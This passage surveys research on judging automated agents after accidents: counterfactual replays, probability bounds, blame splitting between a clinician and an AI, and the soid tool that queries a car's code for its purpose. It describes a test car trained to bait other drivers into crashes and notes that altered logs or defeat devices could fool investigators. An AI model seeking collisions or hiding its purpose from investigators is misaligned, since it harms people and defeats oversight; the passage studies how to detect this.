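They motivate counterfactual stability with a step that has four possible outcomes. The action taken gives them probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and the alternative gives 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. One way to model the luck is to lay the outcomes end to end along a line from 0 to 1, each as long as its probability, and choose the outcome where a random point lands. If outcome 2 occurred, the point lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative action, the same point lands on outcome 3 if the outcomes are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, but on outcome 4 if the order is 1, 2, 4, 3. Both orders match the MDP's probabilities. But the switch to outcome 3 is strange, since the alternative makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 just as likely. Counterfactual stability rules out that switch.

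The Gumbel-max model is one structural causal model that satisfies the principle. It picks the next state by a contest:

$$S_{t+1} = \arg\max_{j}\ \big[\log P(S_t, A_t, j) + G_j\big].$$

Each possible next state $j$ gets a score, which is the logarithm of its probability plus a random number $G_j$ from the Gumbel distribution, and the state with the highest score becomes the next state. The Gumbel distribution ensures that each state is chosen with exactly its probability in the MDP. To replay a step with a different action, an algorithm samples sets of random numbers that would have given the observed state the highest score, then recomputes the scores using the same numbers and the new action's probabilities.

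For the car that coasted on the ice, this model gives 0.11. Oberst and Sontag prove that, with only two outcomes, stability implies that switching to the action with the better odds never turns a good outcome into a bad one. So braking also misses in the 10 approaches where coasting misses, which leaves 10 rescues among the other 90. When both actions carry a risk of 0.5, the relative odds don't change, so the outcome can't either, and the answer is 0.

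The principle is plausible when one action is a better version of the other, such as braking harder. It also suits Oberst and Sontag's purpose, which was to find the hospital patients for whom a learned treatment policy would have made the most dramatic difference. Doctors would then review those patients' records, so a wrong number would waste a little of their time. In a simulation of sepsis care, the replays exposed dangerous assumptions in a learned policy that a standard evaluation had rated too highly.

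In a liability case, a wrong probability could decide the outcome. If the pedestrian jumped at random, swerving the other way would certainly have saved them, but the Gumbel-max model gives a probability of 0 that it would have. The investigator could not detect this error from the transition data.

### Reporting a range instead

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, respond by computing the lowest and highest answers that any compatible causal model could give. Let $p$ be the probability of what happened under the action taken, and let $q$ be the probability of some other outcome under the alternative action. With no further assumptions, the probability that the alternative would have led to that outcome lies between

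$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{q-(1-p)}{p}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \min\left(1,\ \frac{q}{p}\right).$$

For the car on the ice, $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.2$, which gives a range of 0.11 to 0.22. When both are 0.5, the range is 0 to 1.

To derive the bounds, Lally and colleagues treat each value of the chance term as a lookup table that assigns a next state to every combination of state and action. A causal model then gives each table a probability, and these probabilities must add up to the transition probabilities in the MDP. Finding the bounds is an optimisation problem too large to solve directly, because an MDP with 100 states and 3 actions has $100^{300}$ tables. They prove that the solution always reduces to short formulas, since the bounds for any action depend only on its own transition probabilities and those of the action taken.

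A range of probabilities can be enough to settle a dispute. In a civil case, a claimant typically has to show that something is more likely than not. If the claim is that braking on the ice would have avoided the collision, it fails whichever causal model is right, because the probability is only 0.11 to 0.22. If the claim is that the car should have braked on the dry road, the replay gives a probability of 0.90, also regardless of the model. When the range is 0 to 1, the question can't be answered from the MDP.

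Wide ranges are a drawback, and they compound over a long run. Lally and colleagues therefore narrow them with two assumptions, counterfactual stability and counterfactual monotonicity. Monotonicity means that the outcome that occurred can't be less likely in the replay than in the forecast, and an outcome that could have occurred but didn't can't be more likely. Lally and colleagues argue that the Gumbel-max model breaks this sensible rule. In their example, two outcomes each had a 0.3 chance of occurring and neither did. The forecast for a different state gives them 0.4 and 0.6, and the Gumbel-max model moves these to 0.35 and 0.65 for no apparent reason.

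On the ice, the two assumptions narrow the range to between 0.11 and 0.20. The upper limit is 0.20 because that is the forecast probability that braking avoids a collision. The range doesn't narrow to 0.11 alone because Lally and colleagues apply stability only to the outcome that occurred, while Oberst and Sontag also apply it to the runs in which coasting would have avoided a collision.

Monotonicity isn't harmless, though. When the pedestrian jumps at random, learning that the car hit them by swerving left *should* raise the estimate that swerving right would have missed. Stability is worse still in that case, since it forces the answer to 0. Lally and colleagues say that users can drop either assumption if an expert judges that it doesn't hold, and their own results suggest that dropping both costs little. They measured the average width of the ranges in five simulated environments. These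 included two versions of a navigation task on a grid, a sepsis simulator and an aircraft-control task. They also compared the worst reward that their method's policies could receive under any compatible model with the worst for policies based on the Gumbel-max model:

| Environment | Width, both assumptions | Width, neither | Worst-case reward, bounds | Worst-case reward, Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
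| GridWorld, more predictable | 0.08 | 0.10 | 346 | 304 |
| GridWorld, less predictable | 0.55 | 0.65 | −81 | −230 |
| Sepsis | 0.138 | 0.140 | 1,660 | −85 |
| Frozen Lake | 0.31 | 0.36 | 37 | 2.6 |
| Aircraft | 0.18 | 0.19 | −99 | −221 |

The widths are the more informative half of this table. In the less predictable grid, the range covers more than half of the scale on average, so the method is least useful when outcomes depend heavily on chance. The reward comparison is less impressive than it looks because Lally and colleagues choose their policy to have the best possible worst case. No other policy could beat it on that measure, and the experiment shows only how big the gap is. The Gumbel-max policy sometimes had a better average, for example when replaying a sepsis case that had ended in catastrophe, although neither policy reliably improved on what had happened. The speed advantage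 is clearer, since the formulas were 4 to 251 times faster than sampling from the Gumbel-max model.

All of this assumes that the transition probabilities are known, but in practice they have to be estimated from data. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, October 2026) extends the formulas to probabilities given as ranges. Suppose each of the two risks on the ice could be off by 0.05 in either direction. Without the extra assumptions, the range for the probability that braking would have helped then widens from 0.11–0.22 to 0–0.29.

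Collecting more data shrinks only part of this uncertainty. For the more predictable grid, the October paper reports bounds on the reward a better policy would have earned in 100 recorded runs. The average bounds were 183 and 398 when the model was estimated from 10,000 simulated runs, and 241 and 389 when it was estimated from a million. With the exact probabilities, they were still 249 and 387. The remaining uncertainty is about the causal model, and more runs cannot remove it.

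The October paper also uses the bounds to find the decisive actions. Given a run that went badly, an algorithm looks for the fewest action changes that would have raised the expected reward above a chosen threshold, whichever compatible model is true. In one run on the grid, the agent ended up in a fire. Changing one action so that the agent turned back towards the start kept most replays out of the fire, but none reached the goal. With two changes allowed, the best policy instead altered the step that led into the fire, and more than 60% of replays reached the goal. So which actions count as decisive depends on the outcome the investigator compares against.

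The changes found with the Gumbel-max model were often too few to guarantee the result. This is largely expected because one model's prediction is usually less pessimistic than the worst prediction across many models. But an investigator who relied on the Gumbel-max model could name one action as the cause of a crash when changing that action alone might not have prevented it.

### What the car would have done next

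In the replays on the ice, the investigator changed the last action before the impact. If they change an earlier action, the car may enter states it never reached in the actual run, and the replay needs to specify what the car does in those states.

In the braking example, the model treated the ice as one state regardless of how fast the car arrived. More realistically, a car that brakes on the dry road and fails to stop will reach the ice at a lower speed. Suppose that on the ice a slow car hits the pedestrian with probability 0.2 if it brakes and 0.7 if it coasts. The real car arrived fast, braked and hit the pedestrian. With that luck held fixed and no extra assumptions, the formulas put a slow car's collision risk between 0 and 0.25 if it brakes, and between 0.625 and 0.875 if it coasts.

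One option is to repeat the recorded action. The real car braked on the ice, so the replayed car brakes too. The October paper does this, leaving every action as recorded except the few that the algorithm changes. This is convenient because it requires only a log of the run. But at low speed the program might coast instead of braking, because its engineers taught it to avoid skidding. Repeating the recorded braking would then make the car look much safer than it would have been. Another option is to assume the best possible action from then on, as Niu and colleagues do when they divide responsibility among several agents. This can make the system look even safer.

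An investigator might ask what would have happened had this car braked once on the dry road. The natural reading is that someone forces that one action and then hands control back to the program. The investigator then has to know what the program does on ice at low speed, a situation it never encountered in the actual run. This is the other-situations question, so the alternatives question can't be answered without it unless the changed action is the last one that matters or the investigator replaces the whole policy with one whose behaviour is known. Otherwise, the investigator needs the program as well as the log.

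The same problem arises with other agents. If a car brakes earlier, an automated truck behind it will see something different and may act differently, so the replay must also include the truck's program. This raises the question of how much of the resulting change is due to the car's earlier braking and how much to the truck's response.

### Dividing the effect of one action

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to divide the effect of changing one action. In its main example, a clinician and an AI assistant treat a simulated sepsis patient. At each step the AI recommends a treatment, and the clinician accepts or overrides it. The treatment fails. The researchers estimate that if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) instead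 of mechanical ventilation, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success.

That figure includes everything that would have followed, since a patient in a different state gets different recommendations and different overrides. To separate the parts, Triantafyllou and colleagues compare three versions of the run:

- In the actual run, the treatment fails, so the probability of success is 0.
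- In an artificial run, the patient gets ventilation at step 10 as before, but from then on the clinician and the AI act as they would have acted after vasopressors. The probability of success is about 0.374.
- In the full replay, the patient gets vasopressors at step 10 and everyone responds. The probability of success is 0.82.

The effect through the agents' later behaviour is the rise from 0 to 0.374, or 45.6% of the total effect. The effect through the patient's body is the rise from 0.374 to 0.82, or the other 54.4%.

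The Shapley value, which Mu and Najib used to share out the risk of a crash, then divides the agents' part between the clinician and the AI. The AI's response accounts for more of it than the clinician's. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using this division to grade blame. A clinician should foresee what a treatment does to a patient, but may have no way to foresee how a new version of the AI will react. If the clinician isn't answerable for the AI's reactions, they receive 73.5% of the blame for the choice at step 10 instead of all of it.

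This idea is attractive because it separates what an agent did from how others responded. However, the split depends on the order in which the changes are made. Suppose a drug at step 10 cures the patient only if the AI follows it with a second drug, which it recommends only to patients who have had the first. Changing only the later actions has no effect, because the second drug doesn't work without the first. The formula therefore attributes the whole effect to the patient's body and none to the AI. If the investigator instead changed the drug at step 10 first and held the later actions at their recorded values, that change would also have no effect, and the whole effect would be attributed to the agents. Under the published formula, the clinician who made the decision at step 10 would get all of the blame for a missed cure that depended entirely on a reaction they couldn't have predicted.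 It would be fairer to average over the two orders, as the Shapley value already does among the agents.

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In a grid world, two trained agents deliver coloured objects on instructions from a planner, which is a language model. In the recorded run, both agents pick up a pink object. The researchers forced one of them to take a green object instead, and the planner then redirected it to the green delivery point. In a variant, they changed the planner's instruction to "green" instead of forcing the agent's action. The total effect was the same, but the explanation was different. When they changed the agent's action, the effect ran partly through the environment, because the penalties for crossing coloured cells depend on what an agent carries. When they changed the instruction, the whole effect ran through the agent's response,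 because the planner can't affect the environment directly. This helps an investigator distinguish an agent that does something from one that instructs another agent to do it.

In the sepsis simulator, the researchers generated 600 failed treatments and found 8,728 alternative actions that would each have raised the probability of success by at least 0.8. Adding the effect through the clinician alone to the effect through the AI alone misstated their combined effect by as much as 95%, whereas the Shapley shares add up to the combined effect by definition. When the researchers made the simulated clinician trust the AI more, and so override it less often, the clinician's share fell and eventually reached zero. This is a reasonable check, because a method that assigned large shares to an agent that never acts would be hard to take seriously.

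They also divided the environment's part among the patient's states by how much the luck at each step contributes to the uncertainty. In the main example, nearly all of it came from step 13. In 437 other cases, a few states usually accounted for most of it, which suggests that an investigator may need to establish only a few facts about what would have happened.

These numbers also depend on an assumption about chance. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that the possible outcomes of each step have an order, and that a higher value of the chance term never leads to an outcome lower in that order, whatever the agents do. The line with the random point in Oberst and Sontag's example fits this assumption, and there the order of the outcomes decided the answer. Nobody knows the right order for the sepsis simulator, so the researchers repeated the experiments with five more orders chosen at random,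 and the average shares were similar. This is reassuring about the averages, but a clinician assigned 73.5% of the blame for one patient needs that patient's figure to be right. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that future versions could use bounds instead of single estimates.

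## The second view: find out how the agent would have behaved in other situations

An investigator who replays a crash with one action changed often needs to know what the program would have done in states it never reached. Judson and colleagues make that the main question. They point out that an agent rarely fully controls an outcome, because other agents and changes in the environment also affect it. They argue that "what it would have decided to try to do" matters more for working out an agent's purpose than what it might have done.

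The same act can also serve different purposes. Someone who returns a lost wallet while the owner is watching may be honest or afraid of getting caught. We could tell which if we knew what they would do with a wallet that nobody saw them find. Similarly, an investigator can look for a situation in which an innocent purpose and a harmful one would lead to different decisions.

This approach involves only the agent's own policy, so the investigator doesn't have to estimate transition probabilities for traffic or decide which other policies are fair comparisons. Those are two of the harder steps in comparing an agent with its alternatives.

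### Three cars that make the same move

In the main example from Judson and colleagues, two cars meet at a junction. The car under investigation doesn't have the right of way, but the other car is signalling a right turn, so the way seems clear and the car enters. The other car goes straight on, and they crash. The car that entered is at fault because it lacked the right of way. How serious the fault is depends on why it moved, and three kinds of car would have made the same move:

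- A reasonable car relied on the turn signal, as human drivers commonly do.
- An impatient car was recklessly indifferent to the risk of a crash.
- A pathological car looks for opportunities to crash into others, without obvious violations such as swerving into the oncoming lane. Its purpose might be insurance fraud.

An explanation in words wouldn't distinguish the reasonable car from the pathological one. The explanation for either car would be that moving was unlikely to cause a crash and would bring it closer to its goal. The intention quotient wouldn't help much either if the investigator calculates it from the junction onwards and the cars drive alike once they enter it.

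Judson and colleagues use two questions to tell the cars apart. The signal question is whether a different turn signal could have kept the car waiting. The arrival question is whether the car would have waited if it had arrived first and the other car had not been signalling a turn.

| Car | Could another signal have kept it waiting? | Would it have waited if it had arrived first? |
|---|---|---|
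| Reasonable | Yes | No |
| Impatient | No | No |
| Pathological | No | Yes |

The reasonable car moved because of the signal, so it waits if the other car indicates it is going straight on. It has no reason to wait at a clear junction. The impatient car goes in both cases. The pathological car also enters whatever the other car signals, but it holds back at a clear junction to bait the other car into crossing in front of it.

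Waiting at a clear junction isn't damning in itself, since an over-cautious car might do the same. But an over-cautious car would also wait when another car is about to cross. It is hard to think of an innocent purpose for a car that waits when the junction is clear but drives into the path of oncoming traffic.

These answers show what sort of car it is, but not quite that it meant to cause this crash. When the pathological car entered the junction, the other car was signalling a turn, so a collision was unlikely. The pathological car may have found no opportunity to crash, started to move on, and then crashed by accident. The Model Penal Code's rule on conditional purpose would cover a plan to crash whenever a chance arises, but a prosecutor would still have to connect that plan to this collision. This gap matters less for the controller, who released a car that looks for chances to crash,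 no matter which crash reveals this.

### How soid turns a crash log into a proof

Judson and colleagues built a tool called soid, which answers such questions from a program's code and logs. An investigation has four steps:

1. The investigator picks the critical moment from the log, which records the program's inputs at each step. The tool writes that entry as a list of constraints, such as "the other car's position is 1.376" and "its signal is right".
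2. The investigator replaces or loosens some of the constraints. Changing 1.376 to 1.250 gives a single counterfactual scenario, while changing it to "between 1.0 and 1.5" gives a whole family. The investigator also specifies a decision to ask about, such as waiting.
3. The tool translates the program into a logical formula by symbolic execution, which means running the program with symbols in place of the loosened values. Whenever the program reaches a test that could go either way, the analysis follows both branches and records the condition for each.
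4. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes the formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none.

Suppose a car's program contains only two tests. If the other car is signalling right, the car moves. Otherwise, it moves if the other car is more than 10 metres from the junction, and waits if not. Symbolic execution finds three paths through this program and joins them into one formula, in which $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or":

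$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{program} ={}& (\text{signal} = \text{right} \wedge \text{move}) \\
&\vee (\text{signal} \neq \text{right} \wedge \text{distance} > 10 \wedge \text{move}) \\
&\vee (\text{signal} \neq \text{right} \wedge \text{distance} \leq 10 \wedge \text{wait}).
\end{aligned}
$$

In the crash, the other car was 3 metres away and signalling right. For the signal question, the investigator keeps the distance at 3 and lets the signal be left, right or straight. The middle line does not apply because 3 is not more than 10. The solver finds that a signal of "straight" satisfies the last line, so another signal could have kept the car waiting. For the arrival question, the investigator sets the distance to 30 and the signal to straight. Only the middle line applies, so the car would have moved. The answer to the signal question is yes and the answer to the arrival question is no, as they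 should be for a reasonable car.

Real programs have many more paths, but a narrow question eliminates most of them, as it eliminated the middle line here. This is the main reason to expect the method to work after a crash, even if engineers could not have verified the whole program before release. An investigator also needs only the answers to a few questions about one event, whereas verification in advance requires a specification of correct behaviour. Judson and colleagues note that for many decisions nobody agrees on such a specification.

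### "Might" and "would"

A "might" question asks whether the agent makes a given decision in at least one scenario in the family. A "would" question asks whether it does so in all of them. The answer to a "might" question is yes if some set of values makes this formula true, where $\neg$ means "not":

$$\text{scenario} \wedge \neg\text{actual} \wedge \text{program} \wedge \text{decision}.$$

The answer to a "would" question is yes if this formula is true for every set of values:

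$$(\text{scenario} \wedge \neg\text{actual} \wedge \text{program}) \rightarrow \text{decision}.$$

Here "scenario" stands for the constraints that define the family, and "actual" for the situation that occurred. Excluding the actual situation keeps the answer from resting on what the investigator already knows.

To answer a "would" question, the solver searches for a counterexample. If it finds one, or finds a case that makes the answer to a "might" question yes, the investigator receives the full scenario and can use it to frame the next question. Judson and colleagues compare this to cross-examination, in which each question depends on the previous answers. The investigator decides when to stop and what the answers imply about blame.

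In David Lewis's account, "would" and "might" cover only the worlds most similar to the actual one. In soid they cover whatever family of cases the investigator has chosen, so one far-fetched case can turn a "would" answer to no or a "might" answer to yes. The answers also don't show how common a case is. If the program stores a position as a 64-bit number, there are about two quadrillion possible values between 1.0 and 1.5, and the answer to whether the car "might" wait is yes even if it waits at only one of them. The investigator therefore has to look at the case the solver found and ask a "would" question about a narrower family around it.

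The solver's proof is useful because it accounts for every position in the family. Testing them one at a time, at a million per second, would take about 70 years, and a tester who tried a few thousand could easily miss a small range in which the car behaves dangerously.

If a family's constraints contradict each other, it contains no scenarios, so there can be no counterexample and the answer to every "would" question about it is yes. Asking the matching "might" question exposes the mistake, because its answer is no.

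### Keeping the past and freezing the surroundings

Judson and colleagues define a counterfactual as a triple $(\tau, \tau', t^*)$, where $\tau$ is the trace that occurred, $\tau'$ is an imagined trace, and $t^*$ is the moment when the investigator changes the situation. They place two conditions on the imagined trace.

The imagined scenario $\tau'$ must match what happened before $t^*$, so $\tau'(t) = \tau(t)$ for every $t < t^*$. This keeps the scenario related to the crash, and nobody has to work out how the world would have developed from a different past. At $t^*$, the investigator can change anything, even if the jump from the real past to the imagined present is physically impossible.

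After $t^*$, the inputs from the environment must stay constant while the program makes its decision. Otherwise, the investigator would need a model of traffic to predict what the other driver does next, since the program's code determines only what the car decides. Any error in that model would affect the answer. The investigator also sets a time limit for the decision, so the analysis ends even if the program would loop forever. An agent that fails to decide within the limit can be responsible for that failure.

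The disadvantage is that soid can prove what the agent would decide but not whether harm would follow. Even if it proves that a car would enter the junction in front of oncoming traffic, the other driver might brake and prevent a collision. A single question also can't test a plan with several steps. Baiting means waiting and then striking once the other car has entered, and the arrival question tests only the waiting. To test the strike, the investigator has to set up another scenario with the other car already in the junction.

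Changing the present without changing the past can also produce inconsistent scenarios. "If the car had arrived first" describes a different past, but the tool changes only a snapshot. If the program records which car arrived first and the investigator doesn't change that record too, the car's sensors will show a clear junction while its memory still lists the other car as first. The tool will correctly prove what the program would do with those inputs, but that decision would be poor evidence of the program's purpose.

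### Testing the three cars

To test the method, Judson and colleagues trained three cars in a driving simulator. The cars ran the same code and differed only in their decision models, which they learned by trial and error from different rewards. The reasonable car lost many points for a collision. The impatient car earned 2,000 points for completing its trip and lost nothing for a collision. The pathological car earned 500 points for a collision and only 50 for completing its trip. It also earned points for stopping at an empty junction while other cars were waiting to enter. The tool had access only to the program and its logs, not to the simulator.

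| Question | Reasonable | Impatient | Pathological | Average time (seconds) | Program paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the car decide to move? | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 | 1 |
| Might it wait, if the signal could be anything? | Yes | No | No | 8 | 3 |
| Might it wait, if the other car's position could also vary? | Yes | No | Yes | 139–280 | 19 |
| Might it wait, if the signal could be anything and there is a third car nearby? | Yes | No | No | 16–17 | 3 |

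A yes to the question in the first row confirms that the program chose to move, which rules out explanations such as brake failure.

The third row differs from the answers expected for the arrival question, which were no, no and yes, because the researchers ran a broader question than the one they had posed in words. They let the other car's position vary between 1.0 and 1.5 and also left the signal free. The question therefore covered every scenario from the second row, where the reasonable car had already waited for some signal. Its yes in the third row was guaranteed and has nothing to do with baiting. The pathological car's yes is informative, since that car never waited when only the signal varied. The pairs of answers still separate the three cars, but an investigator who saw only the third row would group the reasonable car with the pathological one. Fixing the signal and placing the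 other car outside the junction would have been a better test.

Allowing a range of positions made the analysis roughly 20 to 30 times slower. This is a serious limitation because learned programs often depend on quantities such as distance and speed. The irrelevant third car roughly doubled the time but added no paths. Judson and colleagues report that "might" and "would" versions of a question took nearly the same time, which is true of the quick questions. But with a range of positions, checking whether the pathological car would always move took 166 seconds, while checking whether it might ever wait took 280.

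A bigger limitation of the test is that the researchers knew the three purposes in advance and wrote questions to tell them apart. A real investigator doesn't have a list of possible purposes, and one who asked only the signal question would conclude that the pathological car was merely impatient.

### A health program and a misread pedestrian

Judson and colleagues also applied the method to a program that classifies people's health risk with a decision tree, a learned series of yes-or-no tests. One input to the tree is body mass index (BMI), which the program calculates from weight and height. The calculation requires kilograms and metres, but the program received pounds and inches. This made the BMI about 700 times too small, 0.05 instead of 35, so the program classified a high-risk person as low-risk.

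The tree and the code that runs it are both correct. The fault lies in how the parts of the system fit together, so an analysis of the tree alone would miss it. Soid covers such faults because it analyses the whole program. It confirmed the low-risk result in 0.8 seconds and established in 4 seconds that some other weight would have led to a high-risk result.

That second answer shows that weight affected the classification, but it doesn't identify the bug, since a correct program would probably give the same answer. The weight required is more revealing. If the tree's threshold is a BMI of 30 and the person is 65 inches tall, a correct program would reach the threshold at about 180 pounds, and this one at about 127,000. If the investigator asked again and allowed only possible human weights, the answer would change to no, and the fault would be obvious.

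Judson and colleagues also describe a crash scenario involving more than one automated system, though they don't run it. A pedestrian walks out against the signal, hidden from a car by a turning truck. An automated system at the junction misclassifies the pedestrian as a cyclist and sends the car a misleading warning. The car later detects the pedestrian correctly but can't avoid the crash.

Questions about other situations can help divide the blame here. Suppose the car braked because of the warning, and would have braked harder if the warning had been about a pedestrian. Then the junction system's mistake affected the car's decision, so that system carries much of the blame. If the car ignored the warning and would have ignored a correct one too, the mistake made little difference, and the blame falls on the car. This method gives no numerical shares, unlike the Shapley value, but it needs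 no probabilities.

### What the tool needs from the controller

The tool needs the program's code, so the controller has to hand it over. Judson and colleagues write that "while the human can lie, the car cannot". This is true of the solver's proofs, but a controller could supply an altered log or a different program from the one that was driving. The researchers assume that both are genuine. They mention "defeat devices", software carmakers have used to cheat in emissions tests, and suggest that tamper-resistant logs and cryptographic checks could support their assumption. Asking whether the car decided to move is a partial check, because if the program doesn't reproduce the logged decision, either the program or the log is wrong.

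The tool is also limited to deterministic programs, so it can't examine an agent that picks some of its actions at random. It doesn't support deep neural networks, which many modern learned agents use. These limits exclude many of the systems an investigator would most want to question.

*soid* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool in more detail and still lists neural networks as future work. This version accepts programs in C and C++, and engineers can extend it to other languages that have a suitable symbolic execution engine. For car crashes, an investigator can choose the critical moment with a slider and build questions from menus, without writing any logic. The researchers also warn that an emergency might justify the impatient car's behaviour, and the tool leaves that judgement to people.

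### When the investigator cannot read the program

An investigator without the code may still be able to run the agent. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020), a report from the AI company DeepMind, gives an example of what this can reveal. The researchers placed agents in a T-shaped maze with a reward at one end of the crossbar. The floor was sand whenever the reward was on the left, and grass whenever it was on the right. One agent had trained only in mazes like these, while another had trained with every combination of floor and reward position. In the original mazes, both found the reward at least 98% of the time. When the researchers varied the reward's position independently of the floor, the second agent still found it, but the first succeeded only about half the time because it had learned to follow the floor.

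Investigators can test how an agent would have behaved in other situations instead of proving it, as researchers do when they change the prompts given to a language-model agent. Testing works on any agent they can run, including a neural network, but it covers only the scenarios that someone tries or a computer generates.

Sometimes an investigator can't run the agent either, because it is proprietary or because nobody can simulate its surroundings realistically. Déletang and colleagues studied this case with two identical rooms, each containing a red reward and a green one. A gate to one of the rooms opens at random. In a single recorded episode, the right gate opens and an unknown agent takes the red reward. The investigator wants to know which reward the agent would have taken if the left gate had opened.

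The episode contains no information about the left room, so the researchers brought in knowledge of other agents. They trained one agent to collect red rewards and another to collect green ones, and estimated how each behaves. They then assumed that the unknown agent was equally likely to be of either type. The published figures correspond to agents that take their preferred colour with probability 0.996. After the agent takes red, the probability that it is the red-preferring type is

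$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.996}{0.5 \times 0.996 + 0.5 \times 0.004} = 0.996.$$

The probability that it would also have taken red in the left room is then

$$0.996 \times 0.996 + 0.004 \times 0.004 = 0.992.$$

The prediction of 0.992 from one episode depends almost entirely on the assumption that only two types exist. Suppose a third type takes red in the right room and green in the left, and all three types are equally likely at the start. Taking red in the right room fits the third type as well as the red-preferring one, so the probability of red in the left room falls to about 0.5. Such types are realistic because training can tie a choice to an irrelevant feature of the surroundings, as it did with the agent that followed the floor in the maze.

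Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can make meaningful claims of this kind without a suitable reference population. After a crash involving a proprietary car, the obvious reference population would be other cars on the market. If none of them seeks collisions, the calculation starts with a zero probability that this car does, and no evidence from the crash can raise it. An investigator who suspects that the car seeks collisions therefore has to include that type in the population in advance, or get access to the car's program.

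## Asking both questions together: the pedestrian-crossing study

When an investigator scores a crash on ice, the car may have a high intention quotient but too little agency for a verdict. Cano Córdoba and colleagues propose also scoring the same car in similar situations where its choices affect the outcome more. This combines the two questions, because each score compares the car's policy with alternative policies, and each new scenario puts that policy in a different situation.

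The method is a loop:

1. Compute the quotient and agency of the original trace and apply the thresholds. If they give a verdict, stop.
2. Otherwise, generate a fixed number of nearby scenarios and compute the same two scores for each.
3. Average the scores over the original trace and all the scenarios so far, and apply the same thresholds to the averages.
4. If there is still no verdict, generate more scenarios and average again, up to a limit that the investigator chooses.

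The quotients can be averaged in two ways. The 2023 paper describes an average over traces, while Cano Córdoba's thesis also describes pooling the states of all the traces, which gives more weight to traces with more agency. Suppose the original trace has a quotient of 0.2 and an agency of 0.1, and a single scenario has 0.9 for both. The plain average of the quotients is 0.55, which gives no verdict under the study's thresholds. The average weighted by agency is 0.83, which counts as evidence of intention. An investigator has to choose between the two methods before seeing the scores.

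### Where the scenarios come from

The simplest source of scenarios is a human expert. In a crossing case, the expert might ask what would have happened if the pedestrian had been visible earlier or the road had been less slippery, and then translate each question into a trace in the MDP. This resembles an ordinary accident inquiry, but it takes a lot of the expert's time.

A computer can do most of the work if the investigator splits each state $s_i$ into events $e_i$, such as positions and speeds, and background conditions $c$, such as how slippery the road is and whether a truck blocks the view. The conditions stay constant during the run. A generated scenario keeps the events and changes the conditions:

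$$s_i = (e_i, c) \ \longrightarrow\ s'_i = (e_i, c'), \qquad |c'_j - c_j| < \varepsilon_j \ \text{ for every condition } j.$$

The investigator chooses each $\varepsilon_j$, which limits how far condition $j$ may move from its original value. The altered trace must also be valid and end in a collision.

The 2023 paper lists the car's speed and position among the variables to change, but its formula gives each changed variable one value for the whole trace, which doesn't work for the position of a moving car. Cano Córdoba's thesis corrects this by varying only the background conditions. The technique therefore can't generate a scenario in which the car drove more slowly, so an expert has to write one.

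The remaining option is to define a distance between states and accept any valid trace that ends in a collision and stays close to the original at every step. If nobody has defined a distance for the problem, an algorithm can derive one from the MDP by comparing the effects of each action in different states. Cano Córdoba and colleagues warn that such distances take a lot of computation and are hard to explain to users. They may also suit the task poorly, because scenarios that are close in this sense will tend to have the same low agency as the original crash. If every action has similar effects in two states, the highest and lowest collision risks from those states should also be similar.

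A generated scenario is valid as long as some action could have produced each step, so it does not predict what the car would have done. Suppose the car braked on ice and its speed didn't change. In the study's model, braking on a dry road always slows the car, so a dry-road version of the same trace shows the car coasting. The car's own policy affects only the scores, which forecast what would happen if that policy took over at each state. A careful car can therefore get a low quotient on a trace that ends in a collision.

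### A truck, a pedestrian and a slippery road

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested the method on an invented crash. A car drives along a 60-metre stretch of road towards a crossing, where a parked truck hides a pedestrian. Part of the road is slippery, because of cold weather in the 2023 paper and a puddle in the thesis. The pedestrian crosses and the car hits them.

The model tracks positions to the nearest metre and speeds from 0 to 5 metres per second (about 11 miles per hour). Braking lowers the speed by 1 or 2 metres per second, accelerating raises it by 1 or 2, and coasting keeps it the same or lowers it by 1. On the slippery part, braking and accelerating may have no effect. At each step the pedestrian stays still or moves 1 metre, and is more likely to use the crossing and avoid the car than not. The MDP has about 120,000 states and 400,000 transitions, which is small enough for the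 algorithm to compute a set of probabilities in about a second.

The researchers wrote both the trace and the car's policy by hand. They programmed the car to reach the end of the street and to hit the pedestrian if an opportunity arose, so they knew the correct answer from the start.

The printed definition of a collision contains an apparent error. If $x$ is the distance along the road and $y$ the distance across it, with subscripts $p$ for the pedestrian and $c$ for the car, a collision is any state in which

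$$|x_p - x_c| \leq 5 \quad \text{or} \quad |y_p - y_c| \leq 5.$$

Taken literally, the "or" means that a car would collide with somebody 50 metres further down the road if they were within 5 metres of it sideways. It would also collide with every pedestrian it passed, including those waiting safely on the pavement. The researchers almost certainly meant "and". But the "or" appears in the version that Cano Córdoba and colleagues published in the conference proceedings and again in Cano Córdoba's thesis, so the text alone doesn't establish which condition the program used. Anyone repeating the study could check the code the researchers released.

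Even with "and", the condition is loose. It counts a car that stops 4 metres short of a pedestrian as having hit them, so the scores are about coming dangerously close.

For the original trace, the quotient is 0.73 and agency is 0.18. With quotient thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75 and an agency threshold of 0.5, this is not enough for a verdict. The quotient misses narrowly, but agency is far too low. The researchers therefore generated scenarios in batches of five by varying the background conditions:

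| Condition | Original crash | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the slippery stretch (metres) | 20 | 10 to 30 |
| End of the slippery stretch (metres) | 45 | 35 to 55 |
| Slipperiness (1 means not slippery) | 2.5 | 1 to 4 |
| Pedestrian's disregard for the car (0 to 1) | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Truck blocks the view | Yes | Yes or no |

They repeated the process five times and report these averages:

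| Traces scored | Quotient | Agency | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original only) | 0.73 | 0.18 | not reported |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 53 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 147 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 227 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 318 |

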